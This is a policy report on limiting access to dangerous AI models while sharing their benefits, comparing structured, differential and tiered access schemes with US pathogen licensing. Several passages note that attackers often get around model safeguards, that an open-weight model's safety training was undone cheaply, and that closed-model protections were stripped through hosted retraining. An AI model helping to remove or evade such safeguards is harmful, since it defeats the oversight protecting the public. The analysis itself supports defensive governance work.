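# Restricting the use of dangerous AI systems while sharing their benefits

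## How use of a system can be separated from its benefits

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do great good and great harm with the same ability. A system that finds flaws in software is useful both to people who repair the software and to people who want to break into it. One policy response is to let only chosen or licensed users operate such a system, and to share what they produce with it with everyone else. Companies, governments and researchers have proposed several versions of this, and by 2026 some were in operation.

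Software security offers an example of people benefiting from an AI system they cannot use. wolfSSL is an open-source code library that encrypts data for about 5 billion devices and applications, including industrial tools, according to Hackread's *wolfSSL Vulnerability Hits IoT, Routers and Military Systems, Update to 5.9.1 Now*. Anthropic, an American AI developer, searched the library with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from the public for fear of misuse. The model found a flaw that would let an attacker forge the certificates devices use to recognise genuine websites and servers, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The library's maintainers released a corrected version on 8 April 2026 and thanked an Anthropic researcher in the release notes for reporting the flaw (Openwall, 2026). Five days later, the Canadian government's *wolfSSL security advisory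 (AV26-344)* (Cyber Centre, 2026) encouraged all users and administrators to update.

A water utility whose pump controllers contain wolfSSL can benefit from Claude Mythos Preview without having access to it or knowing that it exists. The maker of the controllers builds the corrected library into new firmware, the utility installs it, and the forged certificates stop working. But the utility benefits only if it can keep up with such repairs. The security site BeyondMachines warned that older or unsupported devices may never receive the fix. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026), utilities also cannot easily take physical systems offline for repair, and much of the equipment is old and under its vendor's control. The time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use in an attack is shrinking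 to days or hours, according to *Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), a notice from WaterISAC, the water sector's security body.

Claude Mythos Preview is a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of general ability at a given time. Training such a model produces a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine the model's output for any input. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas copying the finished file costs almost nothing by comparison.

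A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and still let outsiders use the model through a hosted interface, such as a web page, an app, or an application programming interface (API), through which other programs can send requests. The developer's computers run the model and return only the answer. If the developer instead publishes the weights, anyone can download and run the model, which is then called an open-weight model.

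Developers also use training and filters to make their models refuse, block or redirect dangerous requests. These safeguards work less well for dual-use capabilities, which serve both protective and harmful ends. A defender and an attacker looking for the same security flaw in a program may send identical requests, and a filter checks only the request. Bengio and colleagues also found that, despite progress, attackers still get around safeguards at a high rate. Both problems push developers and governments towards considering who sent a request as well as its content.

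### Four channels of benefit

People who are not allowed to use a restricted system can still benefit from it in four ways: they can receive finished results, a service, money, or a later or weaker version of the system. This classification is the report's own. "Beneficiary" here means anyone who gains in one of these ways, whether or not they are allowed to use the system. "Benefit sharing" means deliberately transferring such gains to people or countries that do not control the technology.

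The wolfSSL patch is a finished result, and so is a medicine, which a patient can take without access to the model that helped design it. Data can also be a finished result. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the AI company DeepMind gave biologists its AlphaFold 2 model's predictions of the shapes of viral proteins, but did not build an interface for them to run the model themselves. Finished results reach very large numbers of people without any check on who they are. The drawback is that somebody else decides which problems to work on. A utility running obscure equipment gains nothing until a user with access decides to work on that equipment.

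In a service, an outsider submits a problem and the system's operator runs the system on it. Laboratories that print DNA to order already work this way. The customer sends a sequence, the laboratory screens the order for danger, and the customer receives the molecule but not the means of printing it. Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects with Claude Mythos Preview was also a service, although the company chose the projects. A service can create work for the people who receive it, as when some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to write patches.

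Money is the least specific way to share a system's benefits. Bengio and colleagues report, for example, that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical work on society's resilience to AI. Recipients can spend money on what they need most, whereas a patch has a fixed use. But a grant doesn't give them any of the system's capability, and a pledge depends on the donor's continued goodwill.

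Developers can give outsiders a later or weaker version of a system, which is less dangerous. In 2019 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, first shared only the smaller sizes of its language model GPT-2, believing they would produce less convincing fake news. This method was crude because the smaller models were worse at everything. By June 2026 developers could limit models more selectively. That month Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was built on the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, but had added safeguards that pass certain sensitive requests to an older model, according to WaterISAC's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* (2026), written for water utilities. The value of such a version depends on what the developer removes, which may be the capability a security team wanted.

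### Three kinds of gate

Before any of these channels can operate, a gatekeeper, such as a company, an agency or an international body, must first decide who may use the full system. Gatekeepers admit users in three main ways, which differ most in what a party can do if it is refused.

A company can choose a system's users itself, as Anthropic did with its partners for Claude Mythos Preview. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it was adding about 150 organisations because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, in most cases affecting more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before gaining access. Anthropic described no way for an organisation it had passed over to contest the choice, which left pressure as the means available. Nextgov/FCW reported in May that makers and operators of industrial control equipment,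 who were largely absent from the first selection, had complained at roundtables and listening sessions. The June expansion added organisations in power and water, but it is unknown whether the complaints influenced this.

Under verification on application, a company publishes conditions for access and checks applicants' identity, purpose and security before and during access. Schemes that give verified users capabilities closed to the public are called trusted access programmes. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, for security work, is open to customers on paid plans and has had three tiers of access since October 2026. Under an earlier version of its rules, applicants needed a legitimate defensive purpose and Anthropic had to retain users' data. Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two business days. OpenAI has a similar programme, for which it considers individual applicants'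 identity verification and account security, including hardware keys.

There is little evidence about appeals against a failed verification. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, an applicant quoted a support reply that verification "does not support retries or appeals". This is one customer's report, and practice may have changed since. Anthropic mentions reviewing appeals for its general identity checks, which are separate from its cyber programme.

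A state licence is a revocable permission that a public authority grants, on stated conditions, to do what the law otherwise forbids. A statute or regulation sets the criteria, which bind the official as well as the applicant. Under administrative law, a refused applicant can commonly seek review by a higher official or a court, though the scope of review varies between licensing laws and tends to be narrower where national security is involved. The state can also block access that a company has granted. According to CX Today's *Nozomi Networks Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, the US government used export controls to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, and lifted its controls on models of that class at the end of the month. A user could therefore lose access even though the company still approved of them.

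### Structured access

All three gates assume that a developer can let people use a model without giving them the model itself. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) introduced this idea to AI policy and set out the theory behind it. Its main example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had offered since 2020 only through a hosted interface and only to approved users.

Shevlane starts from the observation that software is both information and a tool. People can inspect, copy and share a file of model weights, and on a suitable computer they can also use it to write essays or sort messages. AI researchers had mostly treated models as information and debated which parts to publish. Shevlane argues that this approach cannot work for dual-use technology, because no amount of disclosure gives people enough information for the good uses but too little for the bad ones. Microsoft researchers ran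 into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but users who found a substitute for that code online had a fully working model. People who disclose information also cannot take it back or stop recipients from sharing it.

A developer can let people use an AI system without giving them the information needed to change or copy it. This requires two sets of restrictions. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what purpose, and with which of its capabilities. Some are built into the software, while others are procedural and can be far more selective. For example, a developer that does not want its language model to diagnose patients can ask users what they intend and turn away those who intend diagnosis, instead of removing medicine from the training data. Modification and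 reproduction controls prevent users from altering the system or building their own version of it. Use controls depend on them, because a user who can retrain a model can remove its restrictions.

Shevlane considers whether a developer could enforce these restrictions on a copy that runs on the user's own hardware. The developer could issue expiring software keys, encrypt the weights, or make the model so sensitive to changes in its weights that tampering ruins its performance. Some products have to run locally; a self-driving car, for example, cannot count on an internet connection. Still, Shevlane calls local enforcement an uphill struggle, because the developer cannot watch what happens on a machine it does not own, and a determined user has unlimited time to get around the protections.

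When a developer hosts a model, every request passes through its servers, so it can require a login, limit the number of queries, watch for abuse and block accounts. It can also change the rules as it learns. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a shorter essay by Shevlane, connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects become clear only once they are irreversible. A developer that hosts its model can still withdraw or restrict it after harm appears. But hosting costs money, and Shevlane concedes that academic laboratories may not be able to afford it. The chapter suggests a shared platform that would host many developers' models and decide on access to each by common standards.

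Publishing the weights gives up all of these powers. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a model, which deters casual misusers, but Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall copies people have already stored or posted elsewhere. A later correction reaches only those who choose to install it. People can also remove the safeguards cheaply. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. They argue that we can therefore learn little about the versions other people make by safety-testing the published model. Researchers have also stripped protections from closed models through a hosted retraining service, but there the provider can detect the attempt and stop it.

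There is still a strong case for publishing models. According to Bengio and colleagues, communities with little money can adapt a published model to their own language, outside researchers can examine it closely, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Shevlane hopes that better interfaces will provide some of these benefits, for instance by letting researchers run their analyses on a model without downloading it. Interfaces cannot provide all of them, because a user of a hosted model still depends on the host.

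Open-weight models also limit how long restrictions on a closed model can be effective. They trail the best closed models by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Unless that gap widens, or developers of open models hold back dangerous capabilities, a company that restricts its own model only delays the spread of such capabilities. A delay is still useful for software flaws, because it gives defenders time to fix them. Later proposals for differential access, which would manage access so that defenders gain more than attackers, build on the same reasoning.

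### Who chooses, who benefits, who answers

Shevlane raises the obvious objection that structured access concentrates power in the developer. One reply is that free distribution spreads power less evenly than people suppose. Someone who downloads a model can use it but has no say in how others use it, and many AI tools mostly strengthen people who are already powerful. For example, employees cannot use a firm's surveillance software to monitor their boss. Another reply is that a neutral third party could make the decisions instead of the developer, or a government could set the rules. This second reply answers the objection only where such a body exists. Toh and Jain were still calling for one in 2026, arguing that developers' own assessments are fast but lack independent verification.

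The first question about any scheme that restricts use is who chooses the users, and on what terms. Who benefits is a separate question, and the number of users does not determine the answer. A programme with fifty users may protect millions of people through software patches, while one with thousands of users may produce little that reaches anyone else. Who benefits also depends on how the benefits are delivered and whether the recipients can use them.

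Another question is who is responsible when something goes wrong, whether through a user's misuse, a stolen account or a gatekeeper's bad decision. The terms of one OpenAI programme place much of the burden on the customer, who must compensate OpenAI, without the usual cap on liability, for third-party claims arising from use of the access credentials in breach of the terms. Government bodies are exempt if the law forbids them to agree to this. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten programmes that offer academic researchers AI models or computing power. Nine stated who was eligible, but between five and seven, depending on how one reads the clauses about managing accounts, did not state who was liable for what users did.

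## Licences to work with dangerous pathogens

The United States has licensed work with dangerous pathogens for more than two decades, so there is now evidence about the burdens of licensing and how people have misused their licences. The Federal Select Agent Program decides who may possess, use or transfer several dozen listed pathogens and toxins, called "select agents", including ricin and the organisms that cause anthrax and smallpox. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture's animal and plant health service run the programme.

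At the end of 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered institutions and 8,902 people approved to handle the agents, according to its annual report. Registered laboratories develop vaccines, antibiotics and diagnostic tests, and patients need no clearance to receive them, although sharing vaccines between countries has its own difficulties. The programme credits this work with important discoveries, but it counts shipments and inspections rather than vaccines, so its figures don't show the size of the benefit.

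### From the list to the licence

The licence requirement applies to agents on a list. Congress told officials to consider how badly an agent harms people, how easily it spreads, and whether vaccines or treatments exist when choosing these agents. The two agencies must review the list at least every two years. A laboratory can also ask them to exempt a weakened strain, and if they agree, they publish the decision so that others can use the strain too. This is similar to releasing a weaker version of a restricted AI system. In 2024 the programme refused one such request, for a strain of African swine fever virus.

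Regulators remove agents from the list less predictably than they add them. *Trimming tiers* (2025), a study from Georgetown University, found no published criteria for removing an agent or for moving it out of the strictest category. Agents had been added to that category only twice since 2012, and none had been removed. The study's example is the plague bacterium, which stays in the strictest category because of past weapons programmes, although sanitation and medicine now work well against it.

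To hold listed agents, a laboratory submits the names of the agents and the people who will handle them, and describes the work and the rooms. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate, which covers only the work described in it and typically lasts three years. The laboratory must apply for an amendment to add a room, an agent or a line of research. The programme approved 960 amendments in 2024, 551 of which changed the description of existing work. A few kinds of experiment, such as making a listed agent resistant to a drug, need separate approval. New applicants can wait years. One of the seven institutions admitted in 2024 had applied in 2019.

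Each laboratory must also appoint a responsible official, who can act for the institution and must make sure it complies, so inspectors always have a named person to deal with. The agricultural version of the rules, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires this official to be on site and able to respond to incidents there.

The laboratory decides who has a legitimate need to handle the agents. The FBI then searches electronic records on each of those people for anything on a list set by Congress, which includes serious criminal convictions, unlawful drug use, unlawful presence in the country and a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces. Approval lasts three years. In 2024 the programme granted 4,210 approvals and refused 18 people, four of whom appealed and lost. While the FBI check looks for reasons to distrust someone, a German law of 1900 tested competence by requiring scientists to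 have certain educational qualifications and a state licence before working with dangerous pathogens (Morse, 2015, *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*).

The most dangerous agents, including anthrax, Ebola and smallpox, belong to a category called Tier 1. At the end of 2024, 119 of the 230 institutions were registered for at least one of them. These laboratories must put three physical barriers around the agents, install intrusion alarms, screen visitors and limit access outside working hours. They must also assess each person's suitability before granting access, keep assessing it afterwards, and brief staff every year on how to spot and report suspicious behaviour by colleagues.

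### Inspections, incidents and penalties

The programme carried out 196 inspections in 2024, and its inspectors may arrive unannounced. Laboratories must immediately report any theft, loss or release. Releases include needle injuries and spills that expose a worker. That year the programme received no reports of theft, nine of losses and 273 of releases. In one of the nine losses, the missing material was later found, and the other eight were record-keeping problems. After the releases, 945 people received medical checks or treatment, and none fell ill.

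Unregistered laboratories, such as those that find a listed agent in a patient's sample, reported 190 of the 273 releases and accounted for 876 of the 945 people who needed medical attention. A licence can control only people who know they hold something dangerous. When a diagnostic laboratory identifies a listed agent, it must notify the programme and then either register, destroy the sample or send it to a registered laboratory.

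The penalties rise in steps. A laboratory with serious problems can agree to a supervised plan to correct them. The programme can suspend or revoke its registration, refer it to investigators who can seek fines, or pass evidence of a crime to the FBI. Possessing a biological agent without a peaceful purpose carries up to ten years in prison. Beyond this programme, which covers only the listed agents, the United States has no overarching federal law on laboratory safety and security with enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024).

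In 2024 the programme did not suspend or revoke any registrations, and it referred one institution to investigators over its inventory and records. The programme takes the small number of problems as evidence that most laboratories comply, but a lenient regulator would produce the same numbers. *Trimming tiers* points out that the government has no mechanism for testing whether the rules reduce risk.

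### How licensed holders have failed

The early rules were meant to keep pathogens from outsiders. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group, faxed false details on forged laboratory letterhead to open an account with a supplier of microbes, then ordered plague bacteria by phone. No law stopped him from owning them, and he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Congress responded in 1996 with a law requiring laboratories to register if they sent or received listed agents. After someone posted anthrax spores to American media offices and politicians in 2001, causing 22 cases of disease and five deaths, the FBI asked CDC which laboratories held the bacterium. Morse, a CDC scientist who co-chaired the committee that designed the registration system, says CDC's list was probably incomplete, because laboratories that had not sent or received anthrax since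 1997 did not have to register. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 extended registration to possession and introduced the checks on individuals.

But the FBI came to believe that the spores had come from someone with authorised access. It attributed the attacks to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors were preparing charges. The Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone and closed the case in 2010, so no court tested the evidence.

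If the FBI was right, the check introduced after the attacks would probably not have stopped him. His job gave him a legitimate reason to handle anthrax, and a records search can find past offences but cannot detect intentions. The Army responded with a stricter programme for its own laboratories. A presidential order in July 2010 then required the agencies to create the top tier, and CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) put it into effect. The continuing suitability assessments and the briefings on insider threats date from this change. They rely on colleagues and supervisors to notice warning signs that do not appear in a database.

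The second major failure was an accident. In May 2015 the Defense Department disclosed that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had been shipping live anthrax to laboratories that expected dead spores. Dugway had irradiated the spores to kill them, but some survived, and its tests missed them. The Scientist reported that 86 laboratories had received the shipments, an early count that later rose. The rules exempted dead spores and relied on the sender's own claim to have killed them, so recipients needed neither a licence nor special precautions.

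Under rules introduced in 2017 to address this, a laboratory must use a validated method to inactivate an agent, test that it worked, and keep a certificate as proof. According to Wolinetz (2024), the government had already begun a wider review after several accidents in 2014, when the White House asked two expert panels to examine laboratory safety and the select agent rules. The programme published its first annual report in June 2016, so for its first 13 years the public had no regular account of how many people it approved or what went wrong.

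### What the licence costs research

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) made the best measurement of the cost in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*. They counted research papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the two laws, and compared the counts with the research funding awarded in the United States. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium not on the list. The table gives their figures as Morse reports them, with the rise in cost per paper calculated from the first two columns.

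| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (unlisted) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Papers on the unlisted bacterium also became more expensive, so the rules cannot explain the whole increase. Dividing by the increase for that bacterium, which served as the control, leaves a cost increase of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. These figures probably still overstate the cost of licensing. Morse notes that the study did not allow for changes in the kind of research, the price of laboratory animals, or the expense of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. Funding also surged after the attacks, and new money may go into buildings and staff long before it produces papers. The gap between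 anthrax and Ebola is another reason for caution, since both were subject to the same rules. The increase for Ebola may have been smaller because Ebola laboratories already worked under maximum containment and had less to add.

The laws did not shrink the field overall. Dias and colleagues found more papers, authors and institutions after 2002, and research did not concentrate in a few favoured laboratories. However, authors left the field faster than before, which did not happen among *Klebsiella* researchers. Morse suggests that some of those who left were graduate students who moved on after finishing their degrees.

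Researchers told Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, that they were spending research funds on guards, cameras and walls, Grant reported in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. Some said paperwork had doubled the time their work took. They had to record precise volumes even when moving drops between containers in the same laboratory. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said getting into a high-containment laboratory had taken her about a month in 1998 and now took new staff six to nine months. Some of that delay came from the Army's own rules. Still, in a survey cited by Morse, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the agents should be regulated, and they rated the FBI check the most effective part of the system.

 

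The number of people with approval fell by about a third, from 13,171 at the end of 2012, according to Morse, to 8,902 at the end of 2024. Changes to the list may account for part of the fall. *Trimming tiers* warns that having fewer experts would weaken the response to an outbreak or attack, so a rule meant to reduce risk could also make an outbreak or attack more harmful.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

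Inspectors' ability to count samples does not make pathogens much easier to license than AI, because someone can take a trace of bacteria from a vial and grow more without changing the inventory. Many listed agents also occur in nature, where a person with some training in microbiology can isolate them. Viruses can even be built from synthetic DNA, and the programme covers only whole genomes, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. The skill and equipment needed to grow and handle these organisms still protect the public.

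A hosted AI model is in some ways easier to supervise than a pathogen. A developer can record every request, while inspectors visit a typical laboratory about once a year. A laboratory that gives up its registration must prove that it has destroyed or transferred every sample. A developer can close an account at once, although it cannot take back answers the user already has. Insiders remain a problem, because a vetted user who plans an attack can have an ordinary reason to use the model, just as Ivins had an ordinary reason to work with anthrax.

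Model weights are harder to protect than pathogens. A thief who copies the file leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. The copy can then spread to any number of people, who need no laboratory and have no culture to keep alive. Revoking a user's licence neither prevents the theft nor stops the spread. The Tier 1 rules on barriers, out-of-hours access and continuing assessment are therefore better suited to the developer's own staff, who can reach the weights, than to customers who only send requests.

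A developer that releases a public version of a restricted model relies on safeguards to remove the danger, much as Dugway relied on irradiation, which failed. AI rules could follow the 2017 rules and require a validated method and a recorded test before the public version is exempt.

Licensing would burden research less for AI than for pathogens. Users of a hosted model don't need secure buildings or guards, though they would still face delays for vetting. Tying a licence to a described project would be harder, because someone using a general-purpose model may change tasks several times a day. Reviewing the list of restricted models every two years would also be too slow for models that developers replace within months.

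## Proposals to grade access by risk: differential and tiered access

The US pathogen rules have two grades, ordinary registration and the stricter Tier 1. Two proposals for AI would grade access more finely, so that fewer people can use a system as it becomes more dangerous. One is *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 paper on software security that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wrote for AI developers. It develops the idea of differential access, which favours defenders over attackers. IAPS criticised developers for deciding what to release based on possible misuse, without systematically asking whether important defenders could use the same capability safely.

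### Three approaches

Under the approach IAPS calls Promote Access, a developer makes a capability widely available, perhaps by publishing the model's weights, and offers defenders early access, discounts or technical support to help them adopt it. This suits lower-risk models, roughly as capable as the open-weight models already in circulation. The developer gives up most of its oversight in exchange for wider access.

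Under Manage Access, the developer gives different users different capabilities. In IAPS's example, the maker of a major operating system could use the model with minimal safeguards, even to automate operations that look plainly malicious. A start-up or an independent researcher could have the model write a proof-of-concept exploit (code showing that an attacker could use a flaw) but not a detailed plan for attacking a particular target. Everyone else would use a version that blocks such requests. This takes a lot of administration, and the checks can slow legitimate defenders.

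Deny by Default limits a model to a few selected users. IAPS reserves this approach for models with extreme capabilities, such as giving a small criminal group the powers of a state's hackers, or finding and exploiting flaws faster than the software industry can disclose and repair them. In the strictest version, only the developer and governments could use the model.

### The case for giving defenders access

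IAPS argues that developers should find a way to help defenders even under Deny by Default. Withholding a model from everyone cannot stop adversaries from getting something similar, because they can adapt an open-weight model slightly behind the best, steal a leading model, or build their own. Defenders who had no chance to prepare would then be exposed, a situation IAPS calls an "offensive overhang".

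The time defenders have to prepare depends on how fast others catch up. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a later IAPS memo, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this period a "defender's window". Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn, however, that finding flaws faster creates more openings for attackers if organisations such as hospitals and utilities cannot repair their software.

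Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, also assumes that attackers will get these tools, but concludes that developers should make closed models widely available and monitor their use. Saxe argues that attackers gain little from a closed model, because its developer watches for abuse and they can use an open-weight model with its safety training removed. Defenders, in Saxe's view, are more numerous, have more computing power, and can check software before releasing it. As evidence, Saxe points out that AI has for several years been able to help trick people into giving up passwords without transforming how attackers work.

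That evidence comes from weaker models, and the argument is least convincing when a closed model is well ahead of the open ones. Attackers then have a reason to use the closed model, and the only barriers are monitoring and safeguards, which they often get around. Still, Saxe is right that strict limits hinder defenders somewhat. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), the defensive effect of a fully closed model can be narrow, impossible for outsiders to reproduce, and dependent on one company's private choices. The paper favours verified access for defenders, combined with monitoring, which is close to Manage Access.

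### Choosing the users

IAPS sets out a six-step process for developers, which starts with measuring the model's hacking skill on a scale from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The scale runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (a well-resourced state), with an expert at 4. A model's overall score is its highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another is rated 5. The developer must also consider how much more capable others could make the model, because retraining it or connecting it to other tools is cheap.

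Next, the developer sets a goal, which should be specific enough to narrow down the possible users. "Reducing security flaws in open-source software" leaves too many candidates, while a plan to search existing open-source code suggests security researchers. The developer then assesses the possible users. In the fourth step, the developer chooses one of the three approaches or a blend of them. IAPS does not set a score at which one approach must replace another.

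The last two steps put the choice into practice through company policies, such as early access, and technical controls, such as identity checks and monitoring. Monitoring is difficult because a security firm's requests may reveal its clients' data or its own weaknesses. IAPS suggests forms of encryption that would let a developer study patterns of use without reading the data. It also notes that developers have a commercial incentive to monitor less than their competitors.

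IAPS ranks defenders by maturity (how well an organisation protects itself and how readily it can adopt AI) and criticality (how much others depend on it). "Keystone defenders", such as Apple, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and government cyber agencies, score high on both. They share top priority with organisations that are critical but less mature, including many energy and water companies. Independent researchers and universities come next as "force multipliers", because few people depend on them directly but they can find flaws in widely used software. They are numerous and hard to oversee, so IAPS expects them to be among the first to lose access if a model's abilities jump.

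IAPS strongly recommends giving advanced capabilities only to organisations that meet basic standards of security and readiness. Many utilities would fail these standards, even though they rank as a top priority. IAPS therefore proposes giving access to the companies that supply and protect utilities, such as equipment makers and firms that monitor networks, so that utilities benefit without having access themselves.

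A utility may also need a simpler tool than a powerful model. IAPS reviewed five attacks or campaigns against critical infrastructure and found that incorrect settings were the sole or main cause of each. In the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline operator, the remote-access system did not require a second proof of identity. A model that finds unknown software flaws would not have fixed that, but a much weaker one that checks settings might have.

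### Four example schemes

IAPS gives four example schemes, each aimed at a particular problem. The table shows who would use the model under each scheme and what other people would receive.

| Scheme | Approach | Users of the model | What others receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Accelerator for infrastructure security | Promote Access | Many security vendors and start-ups | Security products for utilities |
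| B: Authorisation for researchers | Manage Access | Many vetted researchers | Repairs, especially to open-source software |
| C: Rapid response force | Manage Access | A small group of keystone defenders | Software with fewer flaws at release |
| D: Adversarial testing as a service | Deny by Default | Very few operators | Warnings of flaws and results of simulated attacks |

Scheme A needs few technical controls. The difficulty is turning a capable model into a product power companies can trust, so governments would provide realistic test sites and let companies run trials under relaxed rules.

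In Scheme B, a filter would block requests for exploits from ordinary users but allow them from authorised researchers, who might number in the tens of thousands. The researchers would have to prove their identity whenever they used the advanced features and accept closer logging. IAPS expects developers to worry about liability if a researcher causes harm, and suggests that governments offer legal protection to developers that maintain suitable safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a similar scheme with three levels of access for vetted security teams.

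Scheme C is a response to how slowly ordinary patches work. They can take weeks or months to write, and then help only the customers who install them. A few keystone defenders would use AI to find flaws in their software before releasing it, much as Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing search their own code with Claude Mythos Preview. Because these defenders may be competitors, they would need ways to guard trade secrets and perhaps some protection from competition law. IAPS also suggests removing unrelated abilities from the AI, such as knowledge of biology, so that a dishonest employee could do less harm with it.

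### Scheme D: testing as a service

Scheme D is for a model so dangerous that its owner, a government or company, will share it with almost nobody. A very small group runs the model on behalf of other organisations. In one version, the group searches for flaws in software and warns the makers. In the other, it uses the model to imitate a powerful state's attack on a client's network and tells the client where its defences failed. Such exercises normally take weeks or months, and few people have the skill to run them, so automation could make them available to many more organisations.

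Under Scheme D, organisations can benefit from the model without using it themselves. A power company could learn how a foreign state might break into its control rooms without any of its staff sending a request to the model. The group could also test 1,000 companies without creating 1,000 accounts for thieves to target. In Schemes B and C, directly helping more organisations means admitting more users.

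However, clients have to trust the group instead. A realistic test may require access to a company's most sensitive systems, which could put privacy, trade secrets and safety at risk. If an intelligence agency is involved, a client may fear that the agency will keep a flaw for its own attacks. The US National Security Agency did this with a flaw known as EternalBlue, which it had been using since at least 2012 and which the public learned of only in 2017. IAPS would build on the US government's process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws, but accepts that national security could still limit what the group tells people. Clients may also worry that regulators will hold them liable for defects the test reveals.

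A private operator may not want to pay the service's initial costs unless it can recover them, and the price it charges could then exclude the organisations that need testing most. Either kind of operator might give clients only general lessons in order to hide its attack methods, which would make the results less useful for repairs.

IAPS called the situation behind Scheme D hypothetical, but governments have since moved towards it. In *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, Constantin (2026) reports that a US official described a test of this sort on the government's own systems. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the US government to try automated attack tests on federal networks and, if they work, extend them to critical infrastructure and to state and local governments. Existing federal programmes that help outside organisations defend their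 networks are a precedent for offering the results as a public service, and IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* recommends new AI services modelled on them.

### Tiers run by public bodies

The Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM), which Toh and Jain proposed in September 2026, covers AI in general and puts public bodies in charge. Its lowest tier, AI for Learning, consists of deliberately limited systems that people may use anonymously and whose weights developers may publish. AI for Exploration serves researchers and businesses, with registration, identity checks and monitoring that become stricter as capability rises. Only vetted organisations may use Full-Scale Frontier AI, through controlled access that records every use, and developers do not publish its weights.

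Four axes determine a system's tier:

- Capability combines the computing power used in training, scores on standard tests, and tests for dangerous abilities, which count most at the border of the top tier.
- Autonomy runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, start other agents or change its own deployment.
- Domain consequence reflects how much harm the system could do in its field, with fields such as biological design and aviation pushing it upwards.
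- Usage and safety covers the developer's stated purpose and the evidence that its safeguards work, including whether they survive deliberate attempts to train them away.

A system gets a tier from 1 to 3 on each axis, and its overall tier is the highest of these, T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S). A developer therefore cannot put a powerful autonomous agent in the open tier by calling it a teaching aid. But the rule can be too strict. Toh and Jain put any system offered for operational use in controlling critical infrastructure in the top tier, so a modest model that helps a water utility run its pumps would face the same controls as a frontier model. IAPS would generally want such a utility and its suppliers to adopt low-risk tools faster.

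Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to certify each system's tier. An international standards body would publish common criteria, as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for internet protocols. Toh and Jain consider thresholds set by law authoritative but slow and coarse. IAPS leaves the decision to developers but suggests that an independent body could check applicants, especially those that compete with the developer. Neither proposal describes how a refused applicant could appeal.

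The proposals also differ in what they offer people without access. IAPS chooses users partly by how many other people they protect, and Scheme D delivers the benefit as a service. MAIAM offers weaker systems to people outside the top tier, but has no way to pass on what top-tier users produce. Toh and Jain acknowledge that restricting frontier systems concentrates capability in fewer hands, and that some developers will publish powerful models anyway.

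### What nobody has tested

Neither proposal included evidence that graded access reduces attacks. IAPS wrote that, without detailed models of how attackers would use AI, it is hard to justify a restriction or decide how strict to make it. IAPS had not tested its selection criteria on the organisations they would apply to, and it left open whether attackers would respond by hacking the chosen defenders. Toh and Jain did not assign any existing model to a tier, and their graphs of access against capability are illustrative and use no data.

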